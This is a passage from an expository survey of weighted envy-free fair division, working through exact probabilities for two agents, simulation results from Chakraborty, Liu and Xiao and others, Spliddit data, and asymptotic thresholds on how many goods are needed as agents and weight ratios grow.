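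The two factors show the trade-off that Chakraborty and colleagues describe. As r grows, Ben becomes easier to please. His factor rises from 1/2 towards 1, so it can at most double, while Ann's falls from 1 towards 0.

For nearly equal weights, the gain and the loss almost cancel. If Ann's weight is 10 per cent larger than Ben's, her factor falls to 0.909 and his rises to 0.545, so the probability is 0.496. A small inequality in weights therefore barely lowers the probability when tastes vary, whereas with identical goods any inequality rules out a fair division of two goods.

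### Three goods, and an exception

With three goods, weights of 1 and 2 are slightly better than equal weights. The comparison needs the probability for each.

When the weights are equal, someone must get a single good, and that person will be content only if it is worth at least as much to them as the other two together. We call such a good dominant. If a particular good is worth x to Ann, the other two add up to x or less with probability x²/2, the area of a right triangle with legs of length x. The average of x²/2 is 1/6. Any of the three goods could be dominant, so Ann has a dominant good with probability 3 × 1/6 = 1/2, and so does Ben. This gives four cases, depending on whether each of them has a dominant good.

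- Neither has a dominant good, with probability 1/4. Nobody is content with a single good, so no allocation is fair.
- Exactly one person has a dominant good, with probability 1/2. That person takes it and the other is content with the remaining two.
- Both have a dominant good, but not the same one, with probability 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6. Each takes their own, and the third good can go to either.
- Both have the same dominant good, with probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. Whoever misses out on it has envy.

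A fair allocation therefore exists with probability 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. The expected number of fair allocations is higher, 1/2 + 2 × 1/6 = 5/6, because two fair allocations exist whenever Ann and Ben have different dominant goods.

Now let Ann's weight be 2 and Ben's 1. With two agents, weighted envy-freeness is the same as weighted proportionality, so Ann needs two thirds of her total value and Ben needs one third of his. The natural split gives Ann two goods and Ben one. Since the average good is worth a third of the total, this split works if some good is worth no more than average to Ann and no less than average to Ben.

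Each person has either one or two goods above their average. With uniform values the two possibilities are equally likely, since replacing every value v by 1 − v turns one into the other. The split fails only if every good that is above average for Ben is also above average for Ann:

| Goods above average for Ann | Goods above average for Ben | Chance that the split fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/3, if it is the same good |
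| 2 | 1 | 2/3, if Ben's good is one of Ann's two |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/3, if it is the same pair |

Each row has probability 1/4, so the split fails with probability 1/3 and works with probability 2/3. That already equals the figure for equal weights.

The opposite split, with one good for Ann and two for Ben, adds a little. Ann must value her good at least twice as much as the other two together. For a particular good this has probability 1/24, by the same argument as for a dominant good but with a triangle half as wide and half as high. Ann then values both other goods below average, so the natural split fails only if her good is the only one Ben values above average. This has probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Ben must also be content without that good, which rules out the cases where it is worth more than two thirds of his total. Those cases have probability 1/24, leaving 1/6 − 1/24 =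 1/8. Over the three goods, the probability that the natural split fails and the opposite split is fair is 3 × 1/24 × 1/8 = 1/64.

Altogether, a weighted envy-free allocation exists with probability

2/3 + 1/64 = 131/192, or about 0.68.

Weights of 1 and 2 do better here because three goods can be split in exact proportion to them, with one for Ben and two for Ann. Each of the three allocations that do this is fair with probability 1/4, the highest possible for two agents. Equal agents cannot split three goods evenly. They have six allocations, but each is fair with probability only 1/6 × 5/6 = 5/36, or about 0.14. In this case, the higher probability per allocation more than makes up for having fewer allocations.

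The advantage is small and depends on how the values are distributed. The natural split works with probability 2/3 for any continuous distribution. If exactly one good is above an agent's average with probability q, and two are with probability 1 − q, the split fails with probability (q + 1 − q)²/3 = 1/3. But the chance for equal weights depends on how often an agent has a dominant good. In an exponential distribution, where most values are small and a few are very large, an agent has one with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2. A fair allocation then exists with probability 3/4 for equal weights and 19/27, or about 0.70, for weights of 1 and 2, so unequal weights no longer have the advantage.

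It also disappears for larger weight ratios. Repeating the calculation for uniform values with Ann's weight at 3 or 10 gives the last two rows of this table:

| Ann's weight (Ben's is 1) | Chance of a fair allocation, two goods | Chance of a fair allocation, three goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.682 |
| 3 | 0.278 | 0.604 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.261 |

If Ann's weight is 3 and Ben's is 1, her exact share of three goods is 2.25, but she can only receive a whole number of goods. If her weight is 10, her share is 2.73. Ben still needs at least one good, and Ann can give him one without envying him only if it is worth very little to her.

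With a fourth good, a ratio of 3 to 1 fits again, since Ann can get three goods and Ben one. But four goods can also be divided evenly between equals in six ways, while there are only four ways to split them three and one. Each of these allocations is fair with probability 1/4, so the expected number of fair ones is 1.5 for the even splits and 1 for the uneven ones. Unequal weights lead to more fair allocations only if the goods can be divided in proportion to them but not evenly. Even then the difference can be slight, which is consistent with simulations by Chakraborty and colleagues, in which unequal weights made fair allocations rarer in almost every setting.

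## How often do fair allocations exist in computer experiments?

Calculating exact probabilities by hand is manageable for two agents with two or three goods. For larger problems, researchers generate random examples on a computer and count how many have a fair allocation. The main counts for weighted envy-freeness come from Chakraborty and colleagues and from Liu and Xiao.

### Two to five agents with weights 1, 2, 3 and so on

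Chakraborty and colleagues generated 1,000 instances for every combination of two to five agents and two to nine goods. Each instance is a table of every agent's value for every good. They drew all the values in an instance independently from the same distribution. In the 2020 conference version, they used a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 and an exponential distribution with mean 1. They later added a log-normal distribution, which, like the exponential, produces many small values and a few very large ones.

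The experiments used two sets of weights. In one, every agent has weight 1. In the other, agent 1 has weight 1, agent 2 has weight 2, and so on, so with five agents the heaviest is entitled to a third of the total value and the lightest to a fifteenth. For each instance, a program tried every possible allocation. With five agents and nine goods, there are 5⁹, or almost two million.

The results are curves without printed percentages, but the chance that a fair allocation exists can be worked out exactly when there are as many goods as agents. Each agent must then get one good. The heaviest agent must get her favourite, since she needs to value her good at least as much as any lighter agent's. The second heaviest must get her favourite among the rest, and so on. At most one allocation can therefore be fair, so the chance that a fair one exists is the sum of the chances that each of the n!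 allocations is fair.

In the simplest unequal case, three agents with weights 1, 2 and 3 receive one good each, and their values are uniform. If the heaviest agent values her own good at x, she envies no one when she values the middle agent's good at 2x/3 or less and the lightest agent's at x/3 or less. This has probability 2x²/9, which averages 2/27, or 0.074, over all values of x. The same kind of calculation gives 0.213 for the middle agent and 0.713 for the lightest. The product of these three probabilities, multiplied by the six possible allocations, gives a 0.067 probability that a fair allocation exists, compared with 0.222 for equal weights. The table extends this to all four group sizes.

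| Agents (and goods) | Equal weights, any continuous distribution | Weights 1 to n, uniform values | Weights 1 to n, exponential values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 37.5% | 44.4% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 6.7% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 9.4% | 0.54% | 3.2% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 0.018% | 0.55% |

With five agents, five goods and uniform values, a fair allocation exists about 200 times less often when the weights are unequal. A sample of 1,000 instances with unequal weights would usually contain none that has a fair allocation.

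### Four patterns in the results

Chakraborty and colleagues report that fair allocations are "almost always" less common in weighted instances than in equal-weight ones. Part of this gap probably comes from the numbers of goods they tested, which stop at nine. Weights of 1 to 4 add up to 10 and weights of 1 to 5 add up to 15, so identical goods could be divided exactly in proportion to these weights only if there were at least 10 or 15 of them, respectively. With equal weights, an exact division is possible with four or eight goods for four agents, and with five goods for five agents.

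Within the range, the goods can be divided in proportion to the weights but not equally in only two cases: two agents with three goods and two agents with nine. With three goods and uniform values, the exact probability that a fair allocation exists is only 1.5 percentage points higher with unequal weights than with equal ones, a difference too small to detect reliably with 1,000 instances.

They also found that fair allocations become more common as the number of goods grows, because there are more ways to match goods to tastes. Experiments with equal weights show the same pattern. Manurangsi and Suksompong report that when Dickerson and colleagues added goods, envy-free allocations went abruptly from almost never existing to almost always existing. In *Fairly Dividing Non-identical Random Items*, Kale, Kulkarni and Garg (2025) let some goods be generally more valuable than others, and envy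 also fell quickly in their simulations as the number of goods rose. The improvement need not be steady, though, because goods left over after an even split can still cause envy.

Fair allocations became rarer with more agents, which Chakraborty and colleagues attribute to the larger number of preferences to satisfy. There are two conditions for two agents and twenty for five. But larger groups in the experiment also had fewer goods per agent. Eight goods are four each for two agents and fewer than two each for five. Manurangsi and Suksompong's theorem on two goods per agent shows that a larger group is not necessarily a harder case if the number of goods increases with it.

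Uniform values made fair allocations rarer than the two skewed distributions did, because skewed values make it easier to find a good that one agent prizes and the others hardly want. In the available exact figures, fair allocations are also more likely with exponential values than with uniform ones, both for two agents with equal weights sharing three goods and in every row of the table above when the weights are unequal. With equal weights and as many goods as agents, the distribution makes no difference, because each agent needs her favourite good and only the chance that all the favourites differ matters.

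### Five to eight agents sharing eight goods

Liu and Xiao kept the number of goods at eight and generated 10,000 instances for each group of five to eight agents. They do print percentages:

| Agents | Envy-free allocation exists (weights ignored) | Weighted envy-free allocation exists |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.63% | 10.12% |
| 6 | 2.12% | 0.52% |
| 7 | 0.45% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 0.32% | under 0.01% |

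The same table has a third column for the paper's own, looser criterion. Adding weights halves the number of solvable instances with five agents and cuts it to a quarter with six. With seven agents, the percentages correspond to 45 solvable instances without weights and one with weights.

The last row provides a check on the simulation. Eight agents can share eight goods without envy only if they all have different favourites, which has probability 8!/8⁸, or 0.24 per cent. Liu and Xiao should therefore have found about 24 such instances, and they found 32. Chance alone would produce 32 or more in about one run in fifteen, so the difference is no reason to doubt the simulation.

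A similar check works for seven agents and eight goods if the values are independent and uniform. One agent must get two goods and the others one each, which allows 141,120 allocations. An agent who values her single good at x envies no one if she values each of the five other single goods at no more than x, which has probability x⁵, and the pair at no more than x in total, which has probability x²/2. The average of x⁷/2 is 1/16. The owner of the pair envies someone only if she values one of the six single goods above her pair, which has probability 6/16, so she envies no one with probability 10/16. The expected number of envy-free allocations is therefore 141,120 × (1/16)⁶ × 10/16, or 0.0053, so one exists in at most 0.53 per cent of instances. The simulated figure is 0.45 per cent.

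### Different preferences and different weights

Liu and Xiao ran four versions of the experiment, combining two ways of generating preferences with two ranges of weights. In all four, they drew values uniformly between 1 and 10,000.

In one model of preferences, called impartial culture, every ranking of the goods is equally likely. In the other, the goods lie along a line, such as the hours of a day, and each agent's favourite is equally likely to be any of them. The agent's next choice is always the nearest remaining good on one side or the other, with equal probability. For example, an agent who most wants the six o'clock slot will next want either five or seven. Of the 40,320 possible rankings of eight goods, only 128 fit this single-peaked pattern.

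The weights were whole numbers drawn at random, either from 1 to 100 or from 101 to 200. In the higher range, no agent's weight can be twice another's. In the lower range, the largest of five weights is typically about five times the smallest, similar to the ratio in the weights 1 to 5 that Chakraborty and colleagues used. In almost every version, more instances had an envy-free allocation than a weighted envy-free one, and the wider spread of weights made weighted envy-free allocations rarer.

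Liu and Xiao do not state which of the four versions produced the printed percentages. The check with eight agents cannot identify the version, because both models of preferences make each agent's favourite equally likely to be any of the eight goods and so give the same exact figure, 0.24 per cent.

With eight agents and eight goods, the range of weights strongly affects how often a weighted envy-free allocation exists. When values are independent and uniform and the weights are evenly spaced from about 112 to 189, the exact method gives a probability of 0.009 per cent. This is about 26 times lower than with equal weights, although the largest weight is only 1.7 times the smallest. If the weights are instead evenly spaced from 1 to 100, the probability is below one in a billion. The published figure of under 0.01 per cent is consistent with both ranges.

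Liu and Xiao repeated all four versions for house allocation, where each agent gets one good and any spare goods stay unused. With eight agents and eight goods, this is the same problem as before, since a fair division must give each agent exactly one good. With five agents, three goods stay unused, so nobody has to take extra goods that would make the others envious, but nobody can make up for a modest first good with a second one.

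### Sampling error and the choice of weights

If a proportion p of all possible instances has a fair allocation, the share found in a sample of N instances typically differs from p by about √(p(1 − p)/N). This error is largest when p is one half, at 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 instances and 0.5 for 10,000. The 9.5-point gap between the two columns for five agents is far too large to be due to chance.

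Small percentages are less certain in relative terms. The 0.01 per cent for seven agents comes from a single instance, and even if the true rate were five times as high, about one run in 25 would still find at most one such instance. The figure is good evidence that weighted envy-free allocations are very rare in this setting, but the estimate that they are 45 times rarer than envy-free ones is imprecise.

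The choice of weights limits these experiments more than the sample size does. Chakraborty and colleagues tried one unequal set of weights for each group size, and Liu and Xiao averaged over random weights within two ranges. Neither design isolates common patterns such as a widow entitled to half an estate and two children entitled to a quarter each, or one large investor among many small ones of equal size. In such cases, several agents share the same weight, and some numbers of identical goods can be divided exactly in proportion to the weights, such as four or eight goods among the three heirs. Random weights mostly don't allow an exact division of any small number of goods.

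### Real preferences

Both experiments also assume that agents value the goods independently of one another. Heirs may well agree that the house is worth more than the piano, and such agreement makes envy harder to avoid. The best-known source of real values is Spliddit, a website where people list the goods they want to divide and state how much each is worth to them.

Real problems on Spliddit are often as small as the simulated ones. *Fair Division Among Couples and Small Groups* (2025) analyses the 254 Spliddit problems with at least four agents that users had submitted by June 2025, and the median problem has five agents and six goods. Small simulated instances are therefore realistic, though we can learn little from them about large groups.

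In *Fair Allocations for Smoothed Utilities*, Bai, Feige and colleagues found that 71 per cent of Spliddit problems have an envy-free allocation when weights are equal. Those problems vary in size, so the figure cannot be compared directly with a simulation result for a single problem size.

*Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (2019) makes a more direct comparison by running the same algorithm on real and simulated problems. The algorithm, leximin, makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. It found an envy-free allocation in 98 per cent of the simulated problems but in only 55 per cent of 914 real problems from Spliddit. The researchers suspect that Spliddit users agree more about what is valuable. Leximin may miss an envy-free allocation that exists, so the true rates may be higher.

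*Optimizing the Envy Cycle Elimination Algorithm* (2026) describes similar patterns on real data from Spliddit and on several random distributions. However, its experiments measure how much total value a division algorithm loses, not whether a fair allocation exists.

No published experiment appears to test weighted envy-freeness on real data. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods to Asymmetric Agents* (Farhadi, Ghodsi and colleagues, 2017) comes close. It combines bids from eBay auctions with 1,000 random sets of entitlements, but it tests a criterion based on each agent's share, not on comparisons between agents.

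*Putting Fair Division on the Map* (Böhm, Bredereck and colleagues, 2025) gives some indication of what such a test might find. It places real and simulated problems on a two-dimensional map, with similar problems close together, and uses three extreme cases as landmarks. In indifference, everyone values all goods equally; in separability, each agent wants one good that nobody else wants; and in contention, everyone wants only the same single good. Problems with independent random values gather near indifference, while real ones cover much more of the map.

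Weights make no difference at two of these landmarks. Under separability, each agent can have the good she wants and values the other bundles at zero, so the allocation is fair whatever the weights. Under contention, only one agent can have the good, so no allocation is fair, whatever the weights. Under indifference, weights can decide the outcome, as they do whenever goods are identical. The experiments with independent values therefore concentrate on the region where weights matter most and may overstate the effect of weights on real problems outside it.

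But in many real problems, too, the agents are nearly indifferent between the goods. Böhm and colleagues count 1,847 Spliddit problems with three agents and six goods, the most common size, and most of these are near indifference. If the agents are exactly indifferent, six goods can be divided fairly with weights of 1, 2 and 3 but not with weights of 1, 1 and 2. An experiment that attached weights to these problems could therefore give very different results for two equally ordinary-looking sets of weights.

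## How many goods make a fair allocation likely among many agents?

The experiments stop at eight agents and nine goods. For larger groups, theorists ask how fast the number of goods must grow with the number of agents for a fair allocation to become almost certain. Their answers are thresholds that hold in the limit, so they cannot be used to determine whether five heirs can divide an estate fairly. Once random variation averages out, unequal weights matter mostly because goods come in whole numbers, and an agent whose share works out to 3.6 goods must receive more or less than that.

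### The model

There are n agents and m goods, and each agent's value for each good is drawn independently from the same distribution on the numbers between 0 and 1. The density of this distribution must stay between two positive constants, α and β, so no range of values is missing or overwhelmingly common. The uniform distribution qualifies, with α = β = 1, and so does a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1. Almost every proof uses the fact that, under these bounds, the chance that an agent values a given good above 1 − x lies between αx and βx. An agent who can look through many goods will therefore find some that are worth almost 1 to her.

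"With high probability" means with a probability that tends to 1 as n grows. "Order n log n" means some constant times n log n, where the constant may depend on α and β but not on n. Logarithms are natural, and log log n grows very slowly, from about 1.9 for a thousand agents to 3.0 for a billion.

With n agents, n goods and equal weights, a fair allocation exists with probability n!/nⁿ, the chance that every agent has a different favourite good. In a large group, each additional agent divides this probability by about 2.7, so a fair allocation is likely only when there are more goods than agents.

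### Equal weights

Dickerson, Goldman and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Rise and Fall of Fairness*, proved that order n log n goods are enough to make a fair allocation likely. Their method gives each good to the agent who values it most. With uniform values, an agent values the goods she gets at n/(n + 1) each on average, which is nearly 1 when n is large, and the goods others get at about 1/2 each. She therefore envies only somebody who holds about twice as many goods as she does. Each good is equally likely to go to any agent, so with enough goods the bundle sizes even out.

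This method uses more goods than necessary because some agents go a long time without receiving one. With 100 agents, it takes about 519 goods on average before everyone has at least one. Manurangsi and Suksompong showed that the method fails with high probability when the number of goods is noticeably below n log n.

The proof of their theorem that two goods per agent are enough if n divides m uses a more careful method. Suppose each agent receives exactly r goods. Link an agent to a good if she values it at 1 − 2(log n)/n or more. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in 1964 that when such links are only slightly more common than (log n)/n, n agents can almost always be paired with n goods along the links. Doing this once for each of r batches of n goods gives every agent r goods that she values at nearly 1. She can then envy another agent only if she also values all r of his goods at nearly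 1. The chance of this is about 1/nʳ, up to logarithmic factors. There are about n² pairs of agents, so with three or more goods each, no such pair is likely to exist. With two goods each, there may be a few, so Manurangsi and Suksompong's full proof removes the links that could lead to envy before it matches agents to goods.

A remainder changes the picture, as the example of 100 agents and 150 goods showed. The same argument works with r + 1/2 goods per agent for any whole number r. In the most even allocation, an agent with r goods envies one with r + 1 whenever she values those at more than r in total. With uniform values, the chance of this is 1/(r + 1)!, because the amounts by which the r + 1 goods fall short of 1 are also uniform, and the chance that k uniform numbers add up to less than 1 is 1/k!. There are n²/4 pairs in which this can happen, so the expected number of envious pairs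 is at least

n²/(4 · (r + 1)!).

This number determines whether a fair allocation is likely when it is very large or very small. There are only nᵐ = e^(m log n) allocations, so a fair one is unlikely to exist if the number far exceeds m log n. If the number is far below 1, it is enough to find an allocation in which every agent's own goods are worth nearly 1 to her, because then probably nobody is envious.

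Both conditions compare (r + 1)! with a power of n. The logarithm of r! is about r log r, so r must grow roughly like log n / log log n for envy to disappear. The table gives rough figures for uniform values.

| Agents | Goods per agent at which the most even allocations almost surely leave envy | Goods per agent at which a simple method probably leaves none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.5 | 14.5 |
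| 1,000,000,000 | 8.5 | 19.5 |

A group a thousand times larger needs only about five more goods per agent. When the number of goods falls between the values in the two columns, neither calculation is enough to determine whether a fair allocation is likely.

*Envy-Free and Pareto-Optimal Allocations for Agents with Asymmetric Random Valuations* (Bai and Gölz, 2021) states a simple special case of a theorem by Manurangsi and Suksompong, which also covers less even allocations. When n agents have uniformly distributed values and giving each agent the same number of goods leaves n/2 goods over, an envy-free allocation is unlikely to exist as long as the number of goods per agent is below a small constant times log n / log log n. So for large enough n, an envy-free allocation very probably exists with 2n goods, very probably does not with 2.5n, and very probably does again with 3n.

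In the simple method in the last column, the agents take turns, each picking her favourite remaining good. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2020) proved in *Closing Gaps in Asymptotic Fair Division* that this gives an envy-free allocation with high probability once there are order n log n / log log n goods, whether or not n divides m. Suppose Bob picks before Alice. She has no chance to take his first pick, which may be worth up to 1 to her. But she picks before each of his later turns, so she values each of her picks at least as much as his next one. Alice envies Bob only if these differences in value add up to less than his first good is worth to her.

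For equal weights, two goods per agent are enough if the number of agents n divides the number of goods m. Otherwise, order n log n / log log n goods are both necessary and sufficient. Manurangsi (2026) still gives these as the known thresholds in *Envy-Free Allocations for Random Non-Additive Valuations*, and extends the divisible case to valuations that are not additive. Each agent may start with any valuation, and the goods are then randomly relabeled in each valuation. For any fixed n, the probability that an envy-free allocation exists tends to 1 as m grows through multiples of n.

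### Unequal weights within a fixed ratio

Manurangsi and colleagues proved that on the order of n log n / log log n goods are also enough for a weighted envy-free allocation, provided the weight ratio stays below some constant as the number of agents grows. Their agents take turns too, but those with larger weights get more turns because the next pick always goes to the agent who has received the fewest goods per unit of weight.

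To see why this works, let Alice have weight 3 and Bob weight 1. When Alice checks for weighted envy, she counts Bob's goods three times as much as her own. If we leave out the first good Bob picked, Alice never has weighted envy towards him, whatever her values are. So only that good can cause weighted envy, and it is worth at most 1 to her, or 3 after the weighting.

Alice has an advantage that offsets it. Each of Bob's later picks is a good that she has already passed over for one she liked at least as much. Because his taste is independent of hers, the value to her of each of these goods is a random draw from below the value of her own latest pick. The difference between the two values is usually substantial, and the weighting triples it just as it triples the value of Bob's first good. The factor of 3 therefore cancels, and Alice has weighted envy only if these differences add up to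 less than Bob's first good is worth to her.

The formal proof follows Alice's picks until Bob has made order log m / log log m of his own. At that point, except with probability of order 1/m³, Alice still values her latest pick at 1/2 or more, and the differences, measured as fractions of her own picks, add up to at least 2. The differences therefore total at least 1 in value, which covers Bob's first good. There are fewer than n² ordered pairs of agents and m is at least n, so the chance that any agent has weighted envy is at most of order 1/n.

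The proof assumes at least 10⁶ · (β/α) · C · n log n / log log n goods. For 1,000 agents with uniform values and weights that differ by a factor of at most 2, this comes to about seven billion goods, or seven million per agent. The theorem therefore describes how the requirement grows, but its bound is too large to be useful for a real group.

A rougher but more realistic estimate is that about 22,000 goods are enough for 1,000 agents with a weight ratio of 2. With uniform values, and as long as Alice's picks are worth nearly 1 to her, the chance that she has weighted envy towards an agent with k goods is at most about 1/k!. If the lightest agent receives eleven goods, the expected number of pairs with weighted envy is about 1,000²/11!, or 0.025. The heaviest agents then have about 22 goods each, so the total is at most about 22,000.

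The method of taking turns does not require the agents to share a distribution. Bai and Gölz observed, for equal weights, that the outcome depends only on how each agent ranks the goods, so an agent cannot tell from it whether the others share her distribution. The weighted order of picks also uses only rankings, so their reasoning applies there too.

### A threshold for weighted proportionality

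Weighted proportionality is a weaker demand than weighted envy-freeness, and its threshold is known exactly. Let μ be the mean of the distribution, so that an agent values all m goods together at about μm. Manurangsi and colleagues showed that the threshold is

m = n/(1 − μ).

The threshold for weighted proportionality is n/(1 − μ) goods, where n is the number of agents and μ is the mean value of a good. If the number of goods exceeds this threshold by any fixed percentage, a weighted proportional allocation exists with high probability for any weights whose ratios stay within a fixed bound. If it falls short by any fixed percentage, there are weights within a fixed bound for which, with high probability, no such allocation exists. The threshold is two goods per agent for uniform values, ten when the mean is 0.9, and a hundred when it is 0.99.

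The formula comes from rounding. Agent i needs a fraction w_i/W of her total value, or about μm · w_i/W. By the matching argument, agents can again receive goods they value at nearly 1, so agent i needs about that many goods, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding up adds less than one good per agent, so all the agents together need fewer than about μm + n goods, which is less than m when m exceeds n/(1 − μ).

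To prove that fewer goods may not be enough, we can choose weights for which rounding makes almost every agent lose almost a whole good. Let a small fraction δ of the n agents be heavy and split a fraction 1 − δ of the total weight equally. The other (1 − δ)n agents are light and split the remaining fraction δ equally.

1. Each light agent has a positive share, so she needs at least one good. Together, the light agents need at least (1 − δ)n goods.
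2. The heavy agents are together entitled to the fraction 1 − δ of the total value, which each of them puts at about μm. No good is worth more than 1 to anyone, so together they need at least about (1 − δ)μm goods.
3. The two groups therefore need at least about (1 − δ)(n + μm) goods.
4. If m is below n/(1 − μ), then n is greater than (1 − μ)m, so n + μm is greater than m. For a small enough δ, (1 − δ)(n + μm) is also greater than m, and there are not enough goods.

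A heavy agent's weight is ((1 − δ)/δ)² times a light agent's. This ratio may be large, but it does not grow with n.

For example, suppose 1,000 agents share 1,500 goods, with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Let 100 heavy agents hold 90 per cent of the weight and 900 light agents the other 10 per cent, a ratio of 81 between a heavy agent's weight and a light agent's. Each light agent needs at least one good, so together they need 900. Each heavy agent is entitled to 0.9 per cent of a total value of about 750, or 6.75. Since a good is worth at most 1, she needs at least seven, and the 100 heavy agents need 700. That makes 1,600 goods, 100 more than there are. With equal weights, each agent is entitled to only about 0.75, so one good that she values at least that much is enough.

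Manurangsi and colleagues compare their threshold with m = n for equal weights. For uniform values the comparison is right, and the requirement doubles from one good per agent to two. But Manurangsi and Suksompong proved the m = n threshold only for distributions with a mean of at most 1/2, and they showed that it fails above that. With 2n − 1 goods and a mean above 1/2, each agent's share exceeds 1, but at least one agent gets no more than one good, which is worth at most 1. The same argument rules out other numbers of goods. With a mean of 0.9 and 8.95 goods per agent, each agent's share is about 8.06, but at least one agent gets no more than eight goods.

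When most goods are worth a lot to everyone, a proportional allocation can also fail to exist under equal weights with almost nine goods per agent, not far below the ten that unequal weights may require. The difference is larger when the number of goods is a multiple of n, where a proportional allocation is always likely to exist with equal weights but may not be with unequal ones. Equal weights work at these multiples because each agent can get the same number of goods and values them all at nearly 1.

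### What this means for weighted envy-freeness

Since weighted envy-freeness implies weighted proportionality, the counting argument rules out weighted envy-free allocations as well.

Suppose values have a mean of 0.9, as they do when each is the best of nine uniform draws, and there are four goods per agent. With equal weights, an envy-free allocation exists with high probability, because n divides m and there are more than two goods per agent. But four goods per agent is well below the threshold of ten, so by the theorem of Manurangsi and colleagues there are weights, with a ratio of at most about 830, for which a weighted envy-free allocation almost certainly does not exist.

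A 12 per cent difference in one agent's weight can be enough to rule out a fair allocation. Suppose 1,000 agents share 4,000 goods, each worth at most 1 to any agent, and everybody values the whole collection at about 3,600. Alice has weight 1.12 and the other 999 agents have weight 1. Alice is entitled to 1.12/1,000.12 of the total value, or about 4.03, so she needs at least five goods. Each of the others is entitled to about 3.6 and needs at least four. Together they need at least 3,996 + 5 = 4,001 goods, one more than there are.

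The same thing happens at any whole number q of goods per agent from one to nine. The agents of weight 1 are entitled to about 0.9q, which is more than q − 1, so each needs q goods. Alice is entitled to slightly more than q, so she needs q + 1. Together the agents always need one more good than there are. When nearly every good is worth nearly 1 to everyone, fairness depends almost entirely on how many goods each agent gets, as it did with identical goods, where one extra resident in a district could spoil a fair division of crates.

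With uniform values, weighted proportionality stops being an obstacle at two goods per agent, so it can't be used to prove negative results beyond that point. Envy between agents with slightly different numbers of goods per unit of weight remains a problem with well over two goods per agent, as it does with equal weights.

### Between the two bounds

These results leave a gap for weighted envy-freeness. Below n/(1 − μ) goods, some weights within a fixed ratio almost certainly rule out a fair allocation. Above order n log n / log log n, no such weights do. In between, the outcome depends on the weights and on the exact number of goods. The upper bound cannot be lowered for every m, because equal weights already require that many goods whenever dividing m by n leaves a sizeable remainder. A condition for unequal weights that corresponds to "n divides m" is missing.

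Part of such a rule follows from the arguments above. Suppose half of the agents have weight 1, half have weight 2, and there are 4.5 goods per agent. That is three goods per unit of weight, so each light agent can get three goods and each heavy agent six. The matching step in the proof of Manurangsi and colleagues works for bundles of unequal sizes as long as the ratio of the sizes stays bounded, so every agent can receive goods that she values at nearly 1. She then has weighted envy only if she also values every good in another agent's bundle at nearly 1. When every bundle has at least three goods, a large group is unlikely to contain any agent who does.

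A weighted envy-free allocation is therefore likely to exist in this case. With equal weights, each agent's share is 4.5 goods, which leaves a remainder of half a good, and an envy-free allocation is unlikely in a large enough group. This is the large-group version of the exception for two agents and three goods, where weights of 1 and 2 also fit the number of goods better than equal weights. When the weights do not fit the number of goods exactly, nobody appears to have worked out which remainders still make a weighted envy-free allocation likely.

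### Weights that spread as the group grows

The bounded ratio excludes some realistic cases. A trade union or a government agency may be entitled to a fixed fraction of the total however many individuals share the rest, so its weight relative to theirs grows with n. Manurangsi and colleagues leave open how many goods are necessary when all agents but one have the same weight and the last agent's weight grows.

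Garg, Narayan and Shen (2025), in *Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division*, give a partial answer. They proved that a weighted envy-free allocation exists with high probability once the number of goods is of order

(W/w_min) · log n,

where w_min is the smallest weight. Their method assigns each good by a separate lottery. An agent's chance of winning is proportional to her weight and rises with the value she reports for the good. On average, she then values her own bundle more highly, per unit of weight, than anybody else's. The actual bundles stay close enough to this average if every agent can expect at least order log n goods. The lightest agent expects m · w_min/W goods, which leads to the formula.

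If one agent holds half of the total weight and the others share the rest equally, then W/w_min is about 2n, so order n log n goods are enough, even though the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest is about n. When that ratio is at most a constant C, W/w_min is at most Cn, so order n log n goods are again enough, which is slightly more than taking turns requires. But the lottery works under weaker assumptions, because different agents' values for the same good may be correlated, provided any two agents still disagree by some minimum amount on average. Agents also have no reason to misreport their values, since each gets the highest expected value by reporting honestly.

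Garg and colleagues did not show that this many goods are necessary. If one agent has weight w and the other n − 1 agents have weight 1, their bound is of order (n + w) log n, which grows in proportion to w once w is much larger than n. For two agents, Manurangsi and colleagues found that the requirement grows only with the square root of the weight ratio, so Garg and colleagues' bound is probably much higher than necessary when one agent's weight is far larger than the others'.

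## How many goods are needed when one agent's weight is much larger?

The thresholds for large groups mostly assume that the weight ratio stays below a fixed limit while the number of agents grows. Manurangsi and colleagues also studied two agents whose weight ratio grows. Let Ann's weight be r and Ben's 1, and let both draw their values independently from a distribution whose density lies between α and β, as before. As r grows, the probability that a weighted envy-free allocation exists tends to 1 if the number of goods m grows faster than √r, and to 0 if m grows more slowly than √r. The same result holds for weighted proportionality, which is equivalent to weighted envy-freeness when there are two agents.

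A requirement of order √r grows much more slowly than the weight ratio r. If Ann's weight rises from 100 times Ben's to 10,000 times, the number of goods they need rises only about tenfold.

### Where the square root comes from

Ben must get at least one good, and Ann must value her own bundle at least r times as much as his. No good is worth more than 1, so her bundle is worth at most m, and she can accept Ben's good only if she values it at about m/r or less. If her values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the least valuable of the m goods is worth about 1/m to her. This is at most m/r only if m² is at least r.

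Doubling the number of goods doubles the value that Ann can give up and halves the value of her least favourite good, so the two agents can have a fair allocation with a weight ratio four times as large.

Ben is much easier to satisfy. Suppose that r is 100 and there are 20 goods, worth about 10 in total to each person. Ben is entitled to 1/101 of his total, or about 0.1, and nearly any single good is worth that much to him. Ann can give up a good that she values at about 0.1 or less, and on average there are two of these. Ben's values are independent of hers, so he values each of these goods at 0.5 on average, five times his entitlement.

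### With too few goods, Ann can spare nothing

The same reasoning shows that a small number of goods is not enough. The density is at most β, so the chance that Ann values a given good at x or less is at most βx.

1. Suppose that Ann values every good at more than m/r.
2. Ben has at least one good in any fair allocation, so r times Ann's value for his bundle is more than m.
3. Ann's own bundle is worth at most m to her, so she has weighted envy and no allocation is fair.
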